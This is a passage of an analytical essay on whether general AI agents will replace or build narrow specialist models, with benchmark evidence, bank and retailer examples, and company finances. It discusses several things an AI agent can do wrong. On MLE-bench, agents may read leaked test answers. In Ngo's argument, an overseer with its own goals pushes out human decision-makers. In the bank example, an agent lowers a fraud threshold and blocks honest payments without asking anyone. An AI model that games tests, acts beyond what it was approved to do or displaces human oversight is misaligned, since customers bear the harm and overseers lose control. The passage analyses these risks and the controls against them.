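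*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* first appeared as a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025). The version that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026 compared two tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The general models did better in all three evaluations, which used exam questions, the public benchmark HealthBench and real clinical queries. On the real queries, the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary in Google's search results.

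One reviewer of the study's first submitted version found "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions, but allowed that the basic observation might be directionally correct (the journal's *Peer Review File*, 2026). Exam questions are also a weak test because they are public, and a general model's training data may have included them along with the answers.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They asked 149 practising physicians to compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The physicians judged answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it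 lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons, rated GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in about 40%. GPT-5.5 tended to give the shortest answers, and physicians generally rated longer answers as more accurate. The biggest concern is OpenEvidence's part in the study. The questions came from its users, it emailed the surveys under a plan it had agreed with the researchers, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts and on the HealthBench questions, where its accuracy score was +14.1, but by a smaller margin.

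Newer general models can't explain why the two studies disagree, since both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and the specialist tool, OpenEvidence, beat it in the later one. Both studies also used HealthBench, so the remaining possible explanations are how each team judged the answers, how it ran the systems, and changes to OpenEvidence itself. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points to the larger problem that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patient outcomes.

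General models have done better in science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests reasoning about real experiments from text and images, and reports an average accuracy of 37.3% for 24 general models and 25.0% for four science-specialised ones. One specialised model reached 29.0%, ahead of several mid-ranking general models. The paper acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialising from differences in size and training, so small specialists may have scored lower mainly because of their size.

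*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) controls for one of these differences. It compares the general model of that name, which has roughly a trillion parameters, with Biology-Instruction, a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying biological data. The general model scored 78.14 against 2.57 on a task about protein fluorescence, and 72.70 against 19.79 on one about enzyme functions. A score of 2.57 suggests that the specialist had barely learned the task, so a stronger specialist might have done much better. The general model made a separate model unnecessary here, but it needed the specialist's data to win, so specialised data still had to be collected.

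Two smaller medical studies also reached opposite results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, clinicians at several centres, who didn't know which system they were rating, preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to specialised systems, including OpenEvidence. *GastroGPT* reports that experts gave a language model customised for gastroenterology 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases and gave general models between 5.6 and 7.8. In that study, as in the Intern-S1-Pro and OpenEvidence comparisons, the winning system belonged to a party that had helped to run the test.

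All of these specialised models are language models, like their rivals. TechTarget describes both clinical tools as based on large language models, and they do language work. The studies are therefore evidence about whether adapting a language model to one field is still worthwhile, and it seems that it sometimes is. They provide almost no evidence about whether a language model could replace a gradient-boosted fraud score.

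Specialisation may also continue inside general models. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes experiments on more than 6,000 small language models, in which researchers trained components on one kind of data, froze them and used them to build new models. Different kinds of data, such as ordinary text and computer code, benefited from different components. The models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, and the advantage of specialised components may vanish in larger ones. If it lasts, the best general model will contain specialised parts that it learned. That would be compatible with Sutton's lesson, and no separate specialised models would remain in production.

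### When a specialist would leave production

Even if a general model detected fraud better than a bank's narrow model, switching could lose the bank money. Suppose the bank screens 10 million payments a day, and the narrow model costs $0.00001 per payment while the general one costs $0.0005. The figures here are invented, but a price gap like this is plausible because a language model does far more computing for each answer. The general model would cost $5,000 a day instead of $100. If the bank loses $200,000 a day to fraud and the general model would cut that by 1%, it would save $2,000 a day, which is less than the extra $4,900 it costs to run.

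If the cost of computing halves every year for both models, the gap falls to $2,450 after one year and $1,225 after two, so switching pays after two years. If the general model cut fraud by only 0.1%, or $200 a day, switching would pay only after five years. If it were no better, switching would never pay, because the narrow model would always be cheaper.

The falling cost of computing, which drives Sutton's argument, favours displacement only where the general model is better at the task. For many narrow tasks, it may not be able to do much better. The details of a payment, for example, contain limited information about whether it is fraudulent, and a good narrow model may already use most of it. The general model is most likely to do better by using information that the narrow one can't read, such as the customer's emails. The extra time customers would wait for a payment to go through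 and the cost of validating a new model also favour keeping the old one.

### What fast, slow or partial displacement would mean for risk

If displacement is fast, a few general models will make many decisions that separate models make now, so mistakes will coincide. Suppose ten banks have separate fraud models, each with an independent 5% chance of missing a new kind of scam. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten trillion. If the banks all use one general model that also has a 5% chance of missing the scam, that chance rises to 5%. Real banks use similar techniques on similar data, so their errors are already correlated and the increase would be smaller.

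Fast displacement would also support Ngo's argument from shared abilities and make a competitive unified agent more plausible, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had built one. A general model that reads a payment and returns a probability is doing a bounded task and has no power to act, just like the specialised model it replaced.

Sutton's version of displacement would create a different problem for the ECB's banks, whose models stay fixed after validation. An agent that learned on the job would keep changing after validation, so a bank would have to monitor it continuously or limit what it could do.

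Slow displacement of specialised models offers limited reassurance about frontier AI risk. The bank's choice of model depends on the price of a prediction and the value of a small gain in accuracy, which have little to do with how capable the best general models are or what their developers let them do. A laboratory could therefore build a dangerous agent even if every bank in Europe still used gradient boosting.

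Partial displacement fits the evidence best so far. General models are taking over language work, though specialised versions remain in use in places, and narrow models still produce fraud and credit scores. The bank would keep its fraud model, but a general agent might replace the investigators who follow up the model's alerts. If the bank started with 200 narrow models, it would then have those 200 and one agent. A survey that counted models would find 99.5% of them narrow, even though the agent now made most of the decisions that used to need a person.

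## General agents that call and build specialist models

A bank with 200 narrow models and one general agent can let the agent call those models and also train new ones. An agent that can only call a fixed set of models is limited to what they can do, but one that can also train models can add whatever is missing, and the bank will end up with more narrow models than it started with.

### How an agent calls a specialist

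Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. The agent looks through the specialist models it can reach and picks one. It converts the image into the format the model accepts, runs the model and gets a probability. It then has to judge whether the answer is plausible and decide whether to report it, try another model or look for something else.

Software can handle the choice of model separately. *Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) describes 55 chest X-ray models, including 17 that detect diseases and 19 that write reports, and another trained model that picks one of them for each request. The other steps are harder to separate. In drug research, for example, an agent can propose a molecule, get quick estimates of its toxicity and of how well it binds to its target, and revise the design. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the binding scores are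 approximations and that some of the other predictors depend on their training data. An agent that trusts the estimates without question could end up with a molecule that scores well only because of their errors.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured how well agents use published scientific models. The agent worked in a closed computing environment that held the specialist models, each with a short note linking to its paper and code. It had to write its own code to run them, as a scientist would. The researchers varied how much they told the agent about the right specialist, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly they asked it to check its answer, its time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and which of three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open language model, it used. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640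 runs in total.

| Task | Specialist alone | Language model alone | Agent's average | Runs with a real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate redshift, a guide to distance, from 20 galaxy images | 0.753 | −2.701 | −0.109 | 35% |
| Find the DNA sequences that switch genes on | 0.746 | −0.030 | 0.625 | 89% |
| Predict how RNA molecules fold | 0.735 | 0.000 | 0.628 | 56% |
| Answer 152 astronomy questions | 0.671 | 0.967 | 0.685 | 91% |

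Each row uses its own measure, on which 1 is a perfect score. The agent's average covers only the runs that finished. The last column, calculated from two of the reported rates, is the share of all runs that finished in time and clearly beat a trivial answer.

The study's main measure is how much of the gap between the language model and the specialist the agent closes. On the galaxy task the agent closed 75% of the gap, but its average score of −0.109 was still worse than the 0 earned by guessing the average redshift every time. The gap was that wide only because the language model did so badly on its own.

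On the astronomy questions, the agent used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, although the general model was much better. The general model alone would have answered about 147 of the 152 questions correctly, while the agent averaged about 104. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents may assume a specialist is always better, or may never test their own answers.

Asking the agent to check its work did little. Across two of the language models, the agent checked only the format of its answer in about three quarters of runs, no matter how firmly it was instructed. A tool that scored the agent's answer against the correct one worked much better, but this is the strongest check possible, and a bank or laboratory would rarely have the correct answers.

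The study covered four tasks in two sciences with a limit of 20 minutes, so agents with more time may fail less often. The researchers also tried Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model, which made about a fifth as many tool errors as the largest Qwen model but closed less of the gap overall.

### How an agent builds a specialist

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, describe an agent that had to recognise birds in sound recordings. It turned the recordings into numerical features and trained gradient-boosted trees, the same family of methods that banks use for credit scores. Its early score was 0.58, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It switched to features from a neural network already trained on other audio, then retrained a different audio network for the task. Finally, it adjusted the training schedule and averaged several saved versions of the model, which brought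 the score to 0.964.

An agent of this kind repeatedly inspects the data, chooses a model family, trains a model and tests it on examples it has held back. Depending on the result, it adjusts the model, starts again with a different family or submits what it has.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of this ability. It uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Kaggle doesn't release the hidden test data, so Chan and colleagues split the public training data into new training and test sets. They score the agent's predictions on the new test set, and the agent gets a medal if its score would have earned one on the original human leaderboard. On Kaggle, a bronze requires finishing in the top 10% in a competition with over a thousand teams, but only the top 40% in one with under a hundred.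 The main result is the share of competitions in which the agent gets any medal. The recommended set-up is 24 hours per competition on one modest graphics processor, with at least three runs.

In October 2024, the best agent won medals in 17.1% of the competitions, or about 13 of the 75. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview language model with AIDE, a program that organises the search for a solution. By February 2026, the highest-scoring entry without a warning about leaked answers had reached 61.3%, or 46 of the 75.

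| System | Date | Competitions | Hours | Any medal | Declared use of leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4o | Oct 2024 | 75 | 24 | 8.6% | No |
| AIDE with o1-preview | Oct 2024 | 75 | 24 | 17.1% | No |
| PiEvolve | Jan 2026 | 75 | 12 | 52.0% | No |
| PiEvolve | Jan 2026 | 75 | 24 | 61.3% | No |
| MLEvolve | Feb 2026 | 75 | 12 | 61.3% | No |
| Disarray | Feb 2026 | 75 | 24 | 77.8% | Yes |
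| MLExpert | 2026 | 22 easier ones | 12 | 72.7% | Not on the leaderboard |

PiEvolve gained 9.3 points when its running time went from 12 to 24 hours, so entries with different time limits can't be ranked directly. But extra time can't explain the rise since 2024, because the 2024 agents had the full 24 hours and MLEvolve reached 61.3% in half that. Hardware also differs, since teams don't have to use the recommended machine.

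Leakage is a bigger problem. In four of the 75 competitions, files that the agent can read reveal the test answers, according to the benchmark's list of known faults. Those four could add at most 5.3 points to a score. Subtracting all 5.3 points from 61.3% leaves 56%, which is still more than three times the 2024 result. The leaderboard flags an entry only when its developers say that their agent used leaked answers, so a missing flag is weak evidence that the agent didn't use them.

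An agent can also find past winning solutions to the competition it is working on. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that some systems search the web while they work, and others draw on collections of advice taken from Kaggle. Excluding the target competition by name doesn't solve this, because entries to a later competition in the same series may reuse its winning code. The language model may also have seen the solutions in training. Nobody knows how much access to past solutions raises scores, and the leaderboard has stopped accepting new entries partly because of such concerns.

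But learning from earlier competitions can be legitimate, since human data scientists do it too. Jin and colleagues collected advice from 148 competitions, keeping it free of any influence from the 12 competitions they used for testing. The advice more than doubled an agent's average normalized score on those 12. Some of the gains on MLE-bench therefore probably reflect useful experience, but we can't tell from the leaderboard which gains came from experience and which from leaks.

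Later results that are not on the leaderboard need similar care. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 60 of the 75 competitions for a system that runs many agents and passes lessons between them, against 55 for Anthropic's Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8. The developers tested the system themselves. *ScienceFlow* (2026) lists medals in 54 competitions, but counts a competition if any of three runs won a medal. An agent with an even chance of a medal on each run would score 50% on average but 87.5% by this count. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) acknowledges that its developers could see the grades between rounds of work on the 22 easier tasks, so they could tune the system to the test.

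MLExpert is a language model with 35 billion parameters. Du and colleagues trained it on scientific problems and other Kaggle competitions, leaving out any that overlapped with the test. Part of the training rewarded it according to the medal its latest solution would have won. Training raised its medal rate from 37.9% to 72.7% on the 22 easier of the test's 75 competitions, level with the much larger GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5 when all of them used the same software. The 2024 result to compare this with is o1-preview's 35.9% on the same 22 competitions, because its 17.1% covers all 75. Each of the 22 competitions is worth about 4.5 points, so MLExpert is one competition behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 77.3%.

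Medals are also a crude measure. In *MLE-World*'s (2026) own 17-task test, 12 tasks never produced a gold medal, and one task with a small leaderboard produced over half of all the golds. Its preferred measure is the percentage of human entries that an agent beats.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four elaborate systems with one plain session, in which the model could read and write files and run code. Each had the same language model, hardware and 24-hour limit on 30 MLE-bench tasks. The plain session matched or beat all four systems with every strong language model tested. One elaborate system did better on average only with a smaller model, and that difference could have been chance. The result suggests that most of the ability is in the general model, and that better general models will build better specialists without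 much special machinery around them.

Kaggle competitions leave out much of the work a company has to do. The organisers have already chosen the question, collected the data and fixed the measure of success. Competitors don't have to convince a regulator that the winning model is sound or replace it when customers' behaviour changes. A high medal rate is therefore good evidence that agents can build a model once the problem is set up, but weaker evidence that firms will let them do the whole job.

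### Small models inside the agent

The agent itself may also consist partly of small models. Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that agents mostly call language models to repeat a few specialised tasks with little variation. They think small models are good enough for many of these calls, as well as better suited and cheaper, and that a system needs a large model only where it has to hold open-ended conversations.

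An agent can save money by using a small model for routine calls. Suppose it makes 50 calls to language models to finish a task, and 40 of them are routine, such as pulling a date out of a letter. At hypothetical prices of $0.02 per call for a large model and $0.001 for a small one, using the large model for every call would cost $1.00. Using the small model for the routine calls would reduce the total to $0.24.

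The saving depends on the small model being reliable. If it gets 1% of the routine calls wrong, the chance of at least one error in 40 calls is 33%, and at 5% it is 87%. If the agent detects the errors, it can have the large model redo those calls, and the total cost barely changes. If it checks only the format of an answer, as in most of the runs that Wiedmann and colleagues looked at, the errors will end up in the result.

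The evidence for Belcak's view is mixed. *The AI Neuroscientist* (2026) describes an agent for brain-imaging data that calls a fixed set of analysis tools. It beat general agents while processing much less text, partly because the general agents kept rewriting the same analysis code. On two of the hardest tasks, it scored near 0.9 while they scored near zero. MLExpert is another success for a smaller model with specialised training. But *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), which tested 57 language models, found that those specialised for using tools did significantly worse than general ones. The best model got only 43.75% right on tasks that required combining several tools. The models tested were from 2025, so that score is probably out of date, but the comparison still suggests that training for tool use in general may not carry over to unfamiliar requests.

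Belcak's argument also faces a commercial objection. A company that serves one large model to millions of customers can keep its machines busy all day, while a bank with twenty small models may pay for machines that sit idle. How much the bank saves then depends on how many routine calls it makes.

### Why better agents could mean more narrow models

If agents make specialists cheaper to build, firms will probably want more of them. Running Praxist on the 75 competitions cost $3,054 in language model use, about $41 per competition, and running Claude Code cost $38,370, or about $512 per competition. The per-competition costs exclude staff time, and a bank needs more than a competition model, but they are small next to a data scientist's pay for weeks of work on one model.

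A hypothetical retailer has many possible uses for prediction, such as forecasting which shops will run out of umbrellas. Thirty of these are worth more than $20,000 a year each, and 300 are worth more than $1,000. If a model costs $20,000 to build and has to pay for itself within a year, the retailer will build 30. If a general agent cuts the cost to $1,000, the retailer will build 300. Better general agents would then have increased the number of narrow models tenfold.

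A bank might see a much smaller increase in the number of specialist models. If validating each credit model costs $15,000, building the models for free would remove only part of the total cost, and most small uses still wouldn't be worth it. We should expect growth mostly where mistakes do little harm and nobody has to approve the model. An agent that builds hundreds of models might also build the same flaw into all of them.

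This weakens the long tail as evidence for Drexler's services picture. In the first worked example, narrow models were slightly more likely to survive under the services picture (0.95) than under the unified-agent picture (0.85). But if unified agents would build and call narrow models, 0.95 is a reasonable figure for both, and the survival of narrow models favours neither picture. Growth in the number of narrow models is no better as evidence, because cheap agent-built models would produce it too.

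The growth in the number of models would fit Drexler's account better if people built most of the new ones by hand, or with bounded tools that stop when the model is finished, than if general agents decided which models to build. To interpret the growth, it would help to know who started each project, which a simple count of models leaves out.

### The overseer

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues that an overseer able to combine modules for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. It would probably also need very long training episodes so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. He accepts that many services can be naturally bounded and short-sighted, but thinks it is much less clear that the overseer can be. If it had goals of its own, it could use the modules to pursue them. He assumes that some combination of the modules can do most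 complex tasks, since otherwise nobody would use this approach.

He also expects people to drop out of the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on how another AI system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems would then merge into one that both decides and acts, perhaps with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats they discussed.

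Drexler's section 38 is the best reply to the claim that an overseer needs to know a great deal. He points out that organisations already have superhuman abilities, though nobody in them knows everything. The person who coordinates a chemical plant needs only a little of what the chemists, accountants and engineers know, because most information stays within each specialty. Merging their work into one opaque system would hide this structure without removing it.

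In Section 39, Drexler proposes a way for software to do the matching. Every task and service is described by a long list of numbers (a vector), chosen so that each service's vector is close to those of the tasks it does well. To measure how close two vectors are, the software scales each to length one, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. With only two numbers per vector, a request at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a service at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 against one at (−0.6, 0.8), so the software would pick the first service. Drexler cites a method that could find the 100 closest of more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

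When no service is close enough, building a new one is slower and requires data and computing the first time. For tasks that this can't handle, Drexler imagines research systems that could search more broadly for new designs and training methods. MLExpert resembles the services he had in mind. It has a defined job, at most 12 hours to do it, and a file of predictions to submit at the end.

Some of the evidence from 2026 supports Drexler. The selector for chest X-ray models suggests that choosing a specialist is itself a narrow task. The coordinator also doesn't have to be the most powerful part of the system. *SciOrch* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter model to decide which of 16 commercial language models should handle each part of a science question. In the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, giving the agent information about how to use a specialist improved its results more than using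 a larger language model did, at least with the open models. Good instructions can apparently replace some of the understanding that Ngo thinks an overseer must have, though someone still has to write them.

The astronomy questions show a weakness in the matching idea. A specialist astronomy model looks like the closest match for a question about Jupiter, but was the wrong choice. Drexler does say that, in a well-trained system, closeness should reflect expected performance rather than similarity of subject. To learn this, the system would need records of how each service, including the general model, had performed, and would have to update them whenever a new model arrived.

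Experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues support Ngo's expectation that systems with divisions specified by people will lose to those that organise themselves. On 14 tasks, a single agent got medals in 55.7% of its attempts. Encouraging it to delegate work to sub-agents lowered this to 45.2%, and three agents working in parallel and messaging each other got medals in 33.3%. The drop with delegation could be chance, but the larger drop with messaging is less likely to be. The agents were copies of one general model rather than different specialists, so the experiments don't directly test Drexler's design.

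None of these experiments shows an overseer acquiring goals of its own. The agents had a fixed task, a time limit and a score to improve, and they could build a good model without any lasting aim. Ngo's warning applies only if the overseer is goal-oriented, so he could be right about where the ability ends up but wrong about the danger.

His assumption that the modules can do most tasks depends heavily on whether the agent can build new ones. An overseer that can call only 55 X-ray models can do little besides read X-rays, whatever its goals, but one that can write code and train models can build the modules it lacks. Drexler's design includes a service that builds new services, which removes the same limit, so it also needs another control on the overseer, such as a person who approves each new service before anyone uses it.

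### A new scam at the bank

Suppose criminals start sending the bank's customers convincing fake invoices. The customers make the payments themselves, so the existing fraud model detects nothing unusual. Managers tell the general agent to cut losses from this scam. The agent reads several hundred case files, runs the existing model on the payments and finds that it gives them low scores. It then trains a new set of gradient-boosted trees, which are fast enough to score payments as they happen.

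| Decision | Who makes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce losses from fake invoices | Managers | Once |
| Which past payments count as examples of the scam | Agent | Once |
| Which model family and which facts about a payment to use | Agent | Once |
| How high a score must be to stop a payment | Agent | Every week |
| The score for each payment | New narrow model | 10 million times a day |

Almost all the activity is in the last row. The bank now has 201 narrow models and one agent.

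Suppose the agent first stops payments with a score above 0.9. This stops 2,000 payments a day, of which 1,200 are scams and 800 are honest. A week later it lowers the threshold to 0.8, which stops 10,000 a day, of which 2,000 are scams and 8,000 are honest. The narrow model hasn't changed, but the agent's decision catches 800 more scams a day and blocks 7,200 more honest payments. Since the managers asked only for lower losses, the agent has no reason to consider the harm to honest customers.

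The bank could limit the agent to proposing a threshold, which a manager would have to approve. The bank would still have 201 narrow models and one agent, but the manager would decide whether catching 800 more scams is worth blocking 7,200 honest payments.

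## Whether profits from narrow models weaken the push toward general agents

The bank's narrow models were already saving it money before it installed its general agent. Those savings could have made the agent look either less or more worthwhile.

If the narrow models already did most of what the bank needed, a general agent had little left to offer, which is a substitution effect. But the savings also gave the bank money to spend on an agent, and companies with profitable ad models can pay for training frontier systems in the same way. This is a finance effect. An agent may also get more out of the narrow models than the staff did, by adjusting thresholds or training new models. This is a complement effect, because having the narrow models makes an agent more valuable. Substitution weakens the push toward general agents, while the other two effects strengthen it.

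### Why agents might add little

Drexler makes the fullest argument for substitution in section 12 of his 2019 report, where he calls the practical incentives for developing AGI agents "surprisingly weak". He reasons that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent. They care how good and reliable a service is, and how much time, money and effort it takes to get. He expects curiosity and long-standing ambitions to draw some researchers toward agents with open-ended goals of their own, but he thinks military and economic competition are stronger forces and that neither requires such agents.

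Drexler also argues that no single service needs every ability, so nobody has to put every ability into one system. He says a unified agent would have to develop each missing ability inside itself, where engineers couldn't see it. He has since withdrawn much of his claim that unified agents would be harder to build, but not his claim that they would add little value.

In section 27 he considers whether competition will force people to hand decisions to AI anyway. He accepts that it will for tactical decisions, where speed matters, since a missile-defence system or trading firm that waits for a person may lose to one that doesn't. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome, so he expects leaders to choose among options the software suggests. A leader short of time could pick one on instinct. A strategy decided slowly can still be carried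 out fast. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it still allows for an immediate counterstrike. He therefore thinks that giving up control of higher and higher decisions would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits, and that senior people will keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

A simpler argument for substitution is that money and researchers' time spent on bounded services can't also be spent on unbounded agents. Services might also make the race less urgent, since a company that can win a market gradually has less reason to gamble on winning it all at once. The first argument has some force over a year or two, when skilled researchers and computing capacity are scarce. Over a longer period, a profitable service attracts more money, some of which can go to agents.

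Drexler compares agents with a set of services that can do nearly anything on request. The narrow models in production today fall far short of that. A fraud-scoring model can't make an agent redundant for work the model doesn't do, such as writing to customers or reading case files.

### The pressure to remove people

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, argues against substitution in his well-known essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He uses "tool AI" to mean a system that only provides information, leaving a person to decide what to do with it. For example, Google Maps suggests a route and the driver chooses whether to follow it. Branwen says people really want to reach their destination without driving, so they will prefer an agent unless it is considerably worse.

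His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. If a person's approval takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the overall speed.

Labour costs, as well as delay, would push the bank toward a general agent. The new model for fake invoices stopped 2,000 payments a day at its first threshold. If an investigator takes ten minutes over each one, that is about 333 hours of work, or 42 people working eight-hour days. At a hypothetical $300 a day each, they would cost $12,600 a day. An agent that could settle a case for $0.50 would cost $1,000 a day. The bank could keep people formally in charge by having two or three staff approve the agent's conclusions, which would take about 17 hours a day at 30 seconds each. But they would probably catch only the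 most obvious errors. Branwen sees signs that operational pressure is similarly leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve decisions without real scrutiny.

The threshold decision is different because it takes a manager only an hour a week, which costs the bank almost nothing. Branwen's argument is strongest for decisions that come up thousands of times a day, and Drexler's for decisions that come up once a week or once a year. They disagree most about work in between, such as planning a month's investigations.

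Branwen also describes chess played with computer help, in which grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From around 2007, he writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games. This shows that human involvement can make the result worse. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and Drexler wants people to keep control of strategy partly because strategic decisions often lack a clear measure of success.

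Branwen's other argument is that acting makes a system better at learning. A medical trial that can stop once the results are clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would. Similarly, an AI system that chooses which data to study next can learn more from less data. He adds that an agent can match any tool, because it can always limit itself to giving advice, and that it will do better whenever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

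Neither of Branwen's arguments for systems that act is an argument for general systems. A trading program is narrow even if no one supervises it. In one of his examples, YouTube replaced a model that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The new system was more like an agent, but it still only recommended videos. The pressure he describes could therefore produce many narrow models that act by themselves, and no unified agent.

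In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo goes further and predicts that firms will drop the chief executive and merge the narrow systems into one. One reply is that a person who only checks whether a plan makes sense need not slow a company down much, because the software has already done most of the thinking. But that person would be more like a board member than a chief executive, since they could stop a plan but would not have written it.

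Branwen accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." If so, profits from narrow models matter only by changing how strong that pressure is.

### Where the next dollar goes

A company's next investment depends on what its managers expect that investment to earn, which may have little to do with where the company's income comes from now.

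Consider a software company that earns $90 million a year from narrow models and $10 million from general agents. It has $30 million to invest, in blocks of $10 million, and its managers estimate how much each block would eventually bring in:

| Investment | First $10 million | Second $10 million | Third $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow models | $14 million | $11 million | $9 million |
| General agents | $20 million | $16 million | $12 million |

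The returns fall from left to right because the company would do its best projects first. The three blocks with the highest returns are the first two in agents ($20 million and $16 million) and the first in narrow models ($14 million). Agents therefore get two thirds of the new money even though they bring in a tenth of the current income.

These are expected returns, so the $20 million might be a 10% chance of $200 million and a 90% chance of nothing. A small company with no other income might not take that gamble, but this one can, because it will still have $90 million a year from narrow models if the project fails. So the finance effect gives the company both money and more tolerance for risk.

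If narrow models already did much of the work that customers want from an agent, substitution might lower the agents' returns by 40%, to $12 million, $9.6 million and $7.2 million. The company would then put two blocks into narrow models and one into agents. The complement effect would raise the agents' returns. If an agent could make the existing narrow models 5% more valuable, it would add $4.5 million in the first year alone, bringing the return on the first block to $24.5 million. This gain would be bigger if the company earned more from narrow models.

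In all of these cases, narrow models bring in 90% of current income, while agents' share of new investment ranges from one third to two thirds. To tell whether narrow models are substituting for agents, we would need to know whether they lower the expected return on agents.

### Meta's advertising money

Meta is a real company with a similar mix. It took $50.08 billion of its $51.24 billion in revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, or about 98%, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). Narrow models rank the ads. The results that Meta (2025) and Meta (2026) published for the third quarters of those two years show how much of that money now goes into capital spending, which includes data centres and computing equipment:

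| Billions of dollars | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.24 | 64.60 | +26% |
| Cash from operations | 30.0 | 32.79 | +9% |
| Capital spending | 19.37 | 34.91 | +80% |
| Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) | 10.62 | −2.12 | |

Some of the spending supports the ad business. Meta can shift computing capacity between training models, running the core business and supporting new products, so the total can't be divided cleanly among them. The best clue is VectorShift's summary of Meta's October 2025 earnings call, according to which the needs of Meta's superintelligence lab would grow most within the 2026 increase. The summary was generated by software and may contain mistakes.

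Meta's finance chief gave a similar account in October 2026. She said AI investments were already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue, whereas spending on the superintelligence lab would take longer to pay off. Meta is investing heavily in both, rather than only in ads, where returns are proven. We should expect this if its managers think general models will eventually earn more per dollar. But Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, controls the company, and he may want Meta to be at the frontier for reasons other than profit.

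The finance effect looks strong in these figures. Cash from operations covered about 94% of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, and nearly all of that cash came from a business that depends on narrow models. But ad income no longer covers all of Meta's spending. At the third-quarter rate, a full year's cash from operations would be about $131 billion, while Meta planned capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of only $784 million for the second quarter and long-term debt of $83.66 billion at the end of June. In October it announced a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise capital, which would leave Zuckerberg in charge. Lenders and shareholders are presumably more willing to supply money because the ads are so profitable, so ad income can also help Meta raise outside money for general models.

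VectorShift also reports that Meta planned to merge about 200 ad models into fewer, more capable ones. If that happens, the number of narrow models could fall while their profits, and the money they provide for general models, continue to grow.

### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic has no advertising business to pay for its research, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The first three columns below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The last column is the share of operating costs that revenue covered, taking costs to be revenue plus the operating loss:

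| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million | 11% |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million | 96% |

The company's net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in its valuation. The 2025 operating loss includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement.

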